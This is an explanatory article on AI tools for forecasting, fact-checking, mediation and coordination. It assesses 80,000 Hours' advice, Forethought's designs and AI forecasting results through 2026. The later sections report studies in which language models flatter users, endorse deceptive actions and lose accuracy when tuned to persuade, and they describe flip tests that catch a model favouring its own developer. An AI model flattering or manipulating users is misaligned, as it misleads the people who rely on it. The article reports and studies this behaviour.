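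Collusion is also hard to spot from outside. In another of Buterin's examples, sellers would charge between $5 and $10 if they acted independently and between $8 and $13 if they colluded, so a price of $8.75 could result from either. Similarly, a deal that every party prefers could be a peace treaty or a cartel. 80,000 Hours advises builders to consider whether a tool favours harmful uses over beneficial ones, but for coordination tools the answer depends heavily on who is making the deal and who is left out. A builder could design a negotiating tool that also accounts for outsiders' interests, but customers might then buy a different one.

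### Wide access and abundance

To guard against power grabs, 80,000 Hours recommends making the tools widely accessible and equipping key institutions to use them. Buterin's essay gives this some support, because victims of collusion can also coordinate. When a group attempted a hostile takeover of the Steem blockchain, its users copied the system into a new one, called Hive, and deleted most of the coins used to vote for the takeover. Citizens resisting a power grab could not do this as easily, because a country is much harder to copy than open-source software.

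Giving everyone the same software would not give them equal power, because whoever has the most computing power can run the most copies. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, raised a related concern in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. She said that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, so a leader with "vast AI workforces" might get round them.

Wide access helps mainly against small cliques, which are only one of the dangers Forethought associates with coordination tools. It could make extortion worse, because anyone who can make unbreakable commitments can also make unbreakable threats. It also doesn't prevent premature lock-in, since every government could sign a binding treaty with good intentions and later regret it. Explicitly temporary commitments, which Forethought lists in *Better Futures*, would address lock-in more directly.

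Another reason 80,000 Hours expects good behaviour is that people who believe AI will make everyone much richer have less reason to fight. The profile cites Eric Drexler's *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2024), which develops an argument from his 2018 talk of the same name. Drexler considers two parties that each own half of all resources, and measures value on a logarithmic scale, so that every doubling of resources is worth the same. If total resources are about to grow a thousandfold, securing a good share of the growth matters much more than getting 90% of the total instead of 50%.

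The effect is easiest to see if grabbing is risky. Suppose each party can settle for half of the new total or try to take 90% of it, and that a failed attempt leaves it with what it had at the start. If resources grow by a factor of k, and an attempt fails with probability p, trying is worthwhile only when

(1 − p) × ln(1.8k) > ln(k)

With growth of 50%, the attempt is worthwhile unless its chance of failing is above 59%. With thousandfold growth, an 8% chance of failure is enough to make the even split better.

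Drexler makes two qualifications that limit how far this supports 80,000 Hours. The first is that people must understand the prospect of abundance in advance, when many will have good reason to doubt that they will get their share. The second is that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic". Someone who wants to rule will not be satisfied with a thousand times more wealth, so the argument is least reassuring about the power grabs that 80,000 Hours calls the most extreme risk.

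### Choosing a project

80,000 Hours draws a criterion from each objection. It favours projects that:

- the market has little incentive to pursue
- are less likely to drive the development of dangerous AI capabilities
- are more useful for good purposes than for harmful ones, or are harder to misuse

The profile admits that applying these criteria is "much easier said than done". A forecasting system falls somewhat short on all of them, because traders will pay for it, it may help AI systems plan, and it gives an advantage to whoever has the best one. Yet forecasting is also among the tools most obviously useful to governments. A tool for ethical reasoning looks better, at least on the first criterion, but few people may want it.

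None of the criteria is about whether anyone will use the tool. Vaintrob raised the worry that people might not several times in the podcast. She suggested that builders could work with particular decision-makers who want help, or make the AI products people already use more reliable, for instance with a benchmark that measures how much better informed people are after using them.

### What "Sometimes recommended" means

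80,000 Hours rates the area "Sometimes recommended" and tells readers that they might do even more good in one of its top priority areas. According to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, the charity was already using this label in about 2016, when it recommended three areas (risks from AI, promoting effective altruism and prioritisation research) and "sometimes recommended" all the others it had investigated.

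In a reply quoted in *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*, 80,000 Hours says its rankings are much less formal than a cost-effectiveness analysis and often change in response to surveys of staff and advisers, other feedback, or events. It also says in *Our list of the most pressing world problems* that it is "pretty sure" its ordering is wrong in some ways.

The work can merit a modest rating for most people and a high one for a few. In its career guide, 80,000 Hours puts loss of control of AI, AI-enabled concentration of power and engineered pandemics at the top, but adds that the right person could have an even greater impact by helping to pioneer an emerging issue. It gives "AI tools for governance" as one example.

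The problem profile describes the right person as entrepreneurial, especially good at navigating ambiguity, and a strong judge of which projects to prioritise. An entrepreneurial attitude helps because there are few jobs to apply for. Judgement matters because 80,000 Hours expects some of the work to have very little impact and thinks some could do harm, and a founder in a new field may have no employer or senior colleague to stop a bad project. The charity therefore advises people to build a network in AI safety first and find others who can help them think through their ideas.

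### How many people?

The profile's summary says it would be great if "something like a few hundred" people worked on the problem, which sounds like a total. Later it expresses hope for "perhaps a few hundred more people". These targets were nearly the same in September 2025, when only a handful of projects were under way. They diverge as the field grows, because the first is met once a few hundred people work on the problem, while the second depends on the date from which new people are counted.

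Forethought is more ambitious. It suggests that perhaps 30% of people in the existential-risk field should already be focusing on AI applications, and that more than half could eventually do so. How many people that means depends on the size of the field, for which 80,000 Hours has two rough figures:

| Group | Estimated size | 30% of it |
|---|---|---|
| People working to reduce risks from AI | Under 10,000 | Up to 3,000 |
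| Researchers in AI alignment and control | Around 1,000 | Around 300 |

The larger figure comes from the charity's problem list and the smaller from its career guide. The existential-risk field also includes people outside both groups, such as those who work on pandemics.

Forethought's share also covers more kinds of work, including risk-targeted applications such as automated safety research, which 80,000 Hours leaves to its other profiles. If people split equally among Forethought's three clusters, 200 to 2,000 of them would work on epistemic and coordination tools. The lower number is close to what 80,000 Hours wants, and the upper one is several times larger. Many of these people would not have to change fields, since Forethought also wants those already working on an important problem to speed up the automation of their own work.

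The two organisations disagree about how many people should enter a field that few have explored. Forethought considers the lack of people a reason for many to enter, and expects them to be able to work in parallel instead of competing for a few positions of influence. 80,000 Hours would rather start with a few hundred people, who could make it easier for others to follow if the field proves promising. Starting small is better if most projects turn out to be useless or harmful, but worse if AGI arrives before the first few hundred people have learned which projects work.

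## The work it recommends and how the tools performed by December 2026

80,000 Hours hopes a few hundred people will work in this area, and many of them would have to create their own jobs. It suggests that they join a team building the tools or found one. Founders don't have to be engineers, because somebody also has to find out what decision-makers want, design an interface they will like and persuade an institution to try the product. Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller co-founded one such company, Elicit. Its software searches research papers and extracts their findings, which saves time for anyone who has to review the evidence before making a decision.

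Other people could make the tools easier to build or adopt by writing benchmarks, collecting records of past forecasting or negotiating mistakes as training data, or solving the privacy problems that keep an institution from using a tool. Someone inside a ministry could fit a tool into the way the ministry already makes decisions and teach colleagues to use it. Readers who can't start yet could learn to run projects at any harmless company, study forecasting or diplomacy, or take a job in government. The government job would still be useful even if companies built all the tools, because officials would need help using them.

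### Three designs

For project ideas, 80,000 Hours recommends Finnveden's 2024 list and Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), a series covering 19 tools. One instalment, *Design Sketches* (2025), describes five in detail, with rough costs and first steps.

The first design extends a feature of the social network X. Users can write a note correcting a misleading post, and the note appears only if many readers across the political spectrum find it helpful. Bots have begun to write notes under the same rule. Forethought would like such notes to appear anywhere on the web. One AI system would write the note and back it with a longer, sourced report. Another would predict whether a large consensus of the page's readers would find the note helpful, so it could appear before readers voted. Forethought guesses that a note would cost between 1 and 10 cents, which is very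 little for a post with thousands of readers.

However, a note that both political camps approve isn't necessarily true. If the camps share a mistake, they may reject a correct note, and in the bitterest disputes hardly any note will win approval from both. The design would therefore help least with some of the factual disagreements that 80,000 Hours most wants to settle.

A second design rates how reliable public figures are. The software collects a person's past statements and sorts a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It then checks the claims against primary sources, the predictions against events and the promises against what the person did. Readers see a score for each type and can inspect the method. Forethought estimates a cost of a few cents to hundreds of dollars per person, depending on how thorough the check is. A pundit could game the score by saying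 only obvious things or deleting failed predictions, so Forethought would also track deletions and how interesting the claims are. Lawsuits are another risk. Finance companies that trade on what firms say are possible first customers, which again makes this partly a commercial product.

Forethought also proposes tests of how far people can trust AI systems. In a "flip test", a tester gives a model two versions of the same dispute, changing only the name of the company involved. A model that treats its own developer more favourably is biased. Testers can also detect flattery by changing which side the user seems to favour. Most people will never look up the results, but journalists might, and developers could train their models on the tests.

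Forethought expects that getting people to use all of these tools will be harder than building them. The tools do the most good if many people use them, but few people will go looking for a fact-checking product. Builders could put the tools into browsers and social networks, or sell them to experts whose work reaches everyone else. Most people benefit from weather satellite data in this way, though almost nobody reads it directly.

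### How good AI forecasts have become

Forecasting is the easiest of these abilities to measure, because events eventually show who was right. Since 2024 the forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments that compare a team of bots with a team of professional forecasters, whom it chooses for their record on the site. When an event happens, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

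If the event doesn't happen, the formula uses the probabilities the teams gave to it not happening. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The table's last column shows what each average score would mean on a single question where the professionals gave the correct answer a probability of 60%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the correct answer |
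|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 54% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 55% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the source of the summer figure, compared ten professionals with the ten best of 274 bots. The difference between the two teams was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). That p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so the result doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. But it would be very surprising if the professionals were still 20 points ahead, as they were in spring 2025.

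In the spring 2026 tournament, typical questions included how many cars Tesla would deliver that quarter. Both teams answered 99 of the questions. The professionals had three days for each and could see one another's forecasts, while the bots had an hour and a half and could not see the professionals' answers. The professionals did better on 64% of these questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

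Individual professionals are still ahead of individual bots. In summer, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. The teams were closer than these rankings suggest, perhaps partly because professionals who have seen each other's forecasts gain less when Metaculus combines those forecasts.

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported that a bot was first and a human second on 20 August, partway through the summer Cup. The news agency AFP reported that AI systems held the top two places when the Cup ended in September, and that no AI had won before. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, considers results like these closer to exhibitions than to strict tests.

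ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an exceptional forecasting record. On its scale, someone who answers 50% to every question scores 50, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100 (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). Superforecasters typically score 68.9, the best specialised AI systems 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 and general-purpose models a little over 61. The best forecasters are therefore about 19 points above the score for answering 50% every time and 31 points below a perfect score.

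In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges a weakness in its benchmark. The superforecasters last made predictions in 2024, on different questions, and the statistical adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports in *Not So Fast* that AI models have not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. In one example, the US Federal Reserve had given no signal, so superforecasters barely changed their forecast of what it would do, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. It also says that Metaculus's professional forecasters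 beat bots "by a large margin", which was true in spring 2025 but not in 2026. A better point is that tournament questions resolve within months, while many decisions depend on what happens over years.

### Better models or better forecasting software?

Metaculus's own bots give some indication of how much of the improvement would have happened without anyone working on forecasting, because they all use the same short prompt with different models. The best of them came second out of 96 bots in spring 2025, 14th out of 134 that fall and 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as bots with more elaborate software overtook them. The spring winner, GreeneiBot2, searches several news and research services in parallel, examines the web pages that will settle the question and combines several forecasts. After its fall tournament, Metaculus concluded from a survey of 39 developers that such choices make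 a much larger difference once everyone uses a frontier model.

But the comparison is imperfect because outside developers could switch to newer models during the tournament, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. Nine of the ten highest-placed developers in its spring survey used GPT-5.4, while Metaculus's best bot ran on GPT-5.1. Reasoning effort, a general model feature, also helped a good deal. Metaculus ran eight models at both normal and higher reasoning effort, and all eight did better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3.

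Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, general progress accounts for most of the gain, and specialised work brought it forward by about half a year. 80,000 Hours hopes for this kind of speed-up, but producing it didn't require a charitable field. Hobbyists made seven of the top ten bots in spring 2026, when outside developers competed for a $50,000 prize pool, and startups made some of the rest. Finance offers much more money. Roberts (2026) found in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* that forecasts by the startup Samaya beat analysts' estimates of company earnings 40 times out of 50.

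### The forecasts that decisions need

Ministers usually need to know how a policy would change the odds of an event, as well as whether the event will happen, and AI is less proven at estimating the effect of a policy. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does. Experts he spoke to thought that the systems had since improved but were still worse than top superforecasters.

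Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose half of all pairs of rival countries are on fairly good terms, with a 2% chance of war, and the other half are hostile, with a 10% chance. The friendlier pairs sign peace treaties 80% of the time and the hostile pairs 20% of the time, and the treaties have no effect on the risk of war. A perfect forecaster would put the chance of war at 3.6% if a pair signs a treaty and 8.4% if it doesn't. A minister who took the difference for the effect of signing would think treaties more than halve the risk.

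Asking about friendly and hostile pairs separately removes the difference. Ten such yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but only a modest expense for an AI system. Alexander reports that at least one company tries something like this, and that nobody has studied how well it works. In the real world, nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty, so the Forecasting Research Institute uses the strategy game Freeciv, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and compare what follows.

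Forecasts of AI progress have also been weak, which matters for a field that wants to help people prepare for AGI. In summer 2026, leading forecasters, both human and AI, gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Alexander cites this as a forecast that was too low. A single surprise doesn't discredit a 5% forecast, but he says top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

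People may also lose two benefits of forecasting if they hand it over to AI. Harford points out that a planning exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, and that Tetlock and his colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. De Neufville is more optimistic, because an AI system can also explain why an outcome is likely and explore many alternatives, faster than human teams can. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes such explanations with forecasts from three AI companies, next to the forecasts of experts and the Metaculus community.

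### Fact-checking, mediation and flattery

A fact-checker can be accurate without making its readers better informed. In a 2024 experiment, Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed people political headlines together with a language model's fact-checks. The model correctly identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts did not make people significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks written by humans did help. When the model wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less, and when it was unsure about a false one, they believed it more. Newer models make fewer errors, but their remaining errors and expressions of doubt could still mislead readers.

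Mediation has produced a more encouraging result. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine" in 2024. Members of a group give their opinions on a political question, and the system drafts statements that the whole group might endorse, then revises them in response to the members' criticism. In experiments with 5,734 people in total, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups often moved closer together. This task is quite different from negotiation between rivals, who have more reason to lie about what they would accept.

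In a 2025 study, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 language models discuss political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting made it up to 27% more so. Where these methods increased persuasiveness, they also tended to make the model's claims less accurate. Tuning a tool to change people's minds may therefore make it worse at informing them.

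Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. People who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up. They also trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. If officials choose their AI advisers in the same way, competition will favour flattering tools. Forethought's flip tests would expose the flattery, provided that someone other than the flattered user chooses the tool.

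Verification systems need a different sort of test because their users include people trying to cheat them. An average score is of little use if a government can find the one case in which the system fails. For moral reasoning tools, testers can check whether a tool is consistent or flatters its user, but they have no answer key for checking whether its conclusions are right.

### Who builds and pays for the tools

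Some of the work has charitable backing. The Future of Life Foundation offered a fellowship for people who wanted to build such tools. Applications have closed, but 80,000 Hours still recommends the fellowship's list of example projects. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, held a hackathon with Elicit in 2025 on using AI to improve reasoning. Alexander thinks it is hard to get politicians to take forecasts seriously and much easier to convince effective altruists, who could use AI forecasts when making grants and working on AI policy.

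80,000 Hours added Forethought's 2026 series to its reading list but still says that "only a handful of projects" are building these tools, which is no longer true of forecasting. Outside developers entered 111 bots in Metaculus's spring tournament. Companies such as Mantic, Preseen, FutureSearch and Cassi AI specialise in forecasting, and Google DeepMind and xAI have submitted systems to ForecastBench. Many of the bots are hobby projects and most of the companies hope to make money, so few people may still be working on forecasting mainly to improve society's decisions. But anyone starting another general-purpose forecaster now has plenty of competition. There seems to be more room in testing causal forecasts and in getting institutions to use existing forecasts. The growth of forecasting also doesn't show how many people are working on verification or moral reasoning, which are harder to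 test and offer no trading profits.
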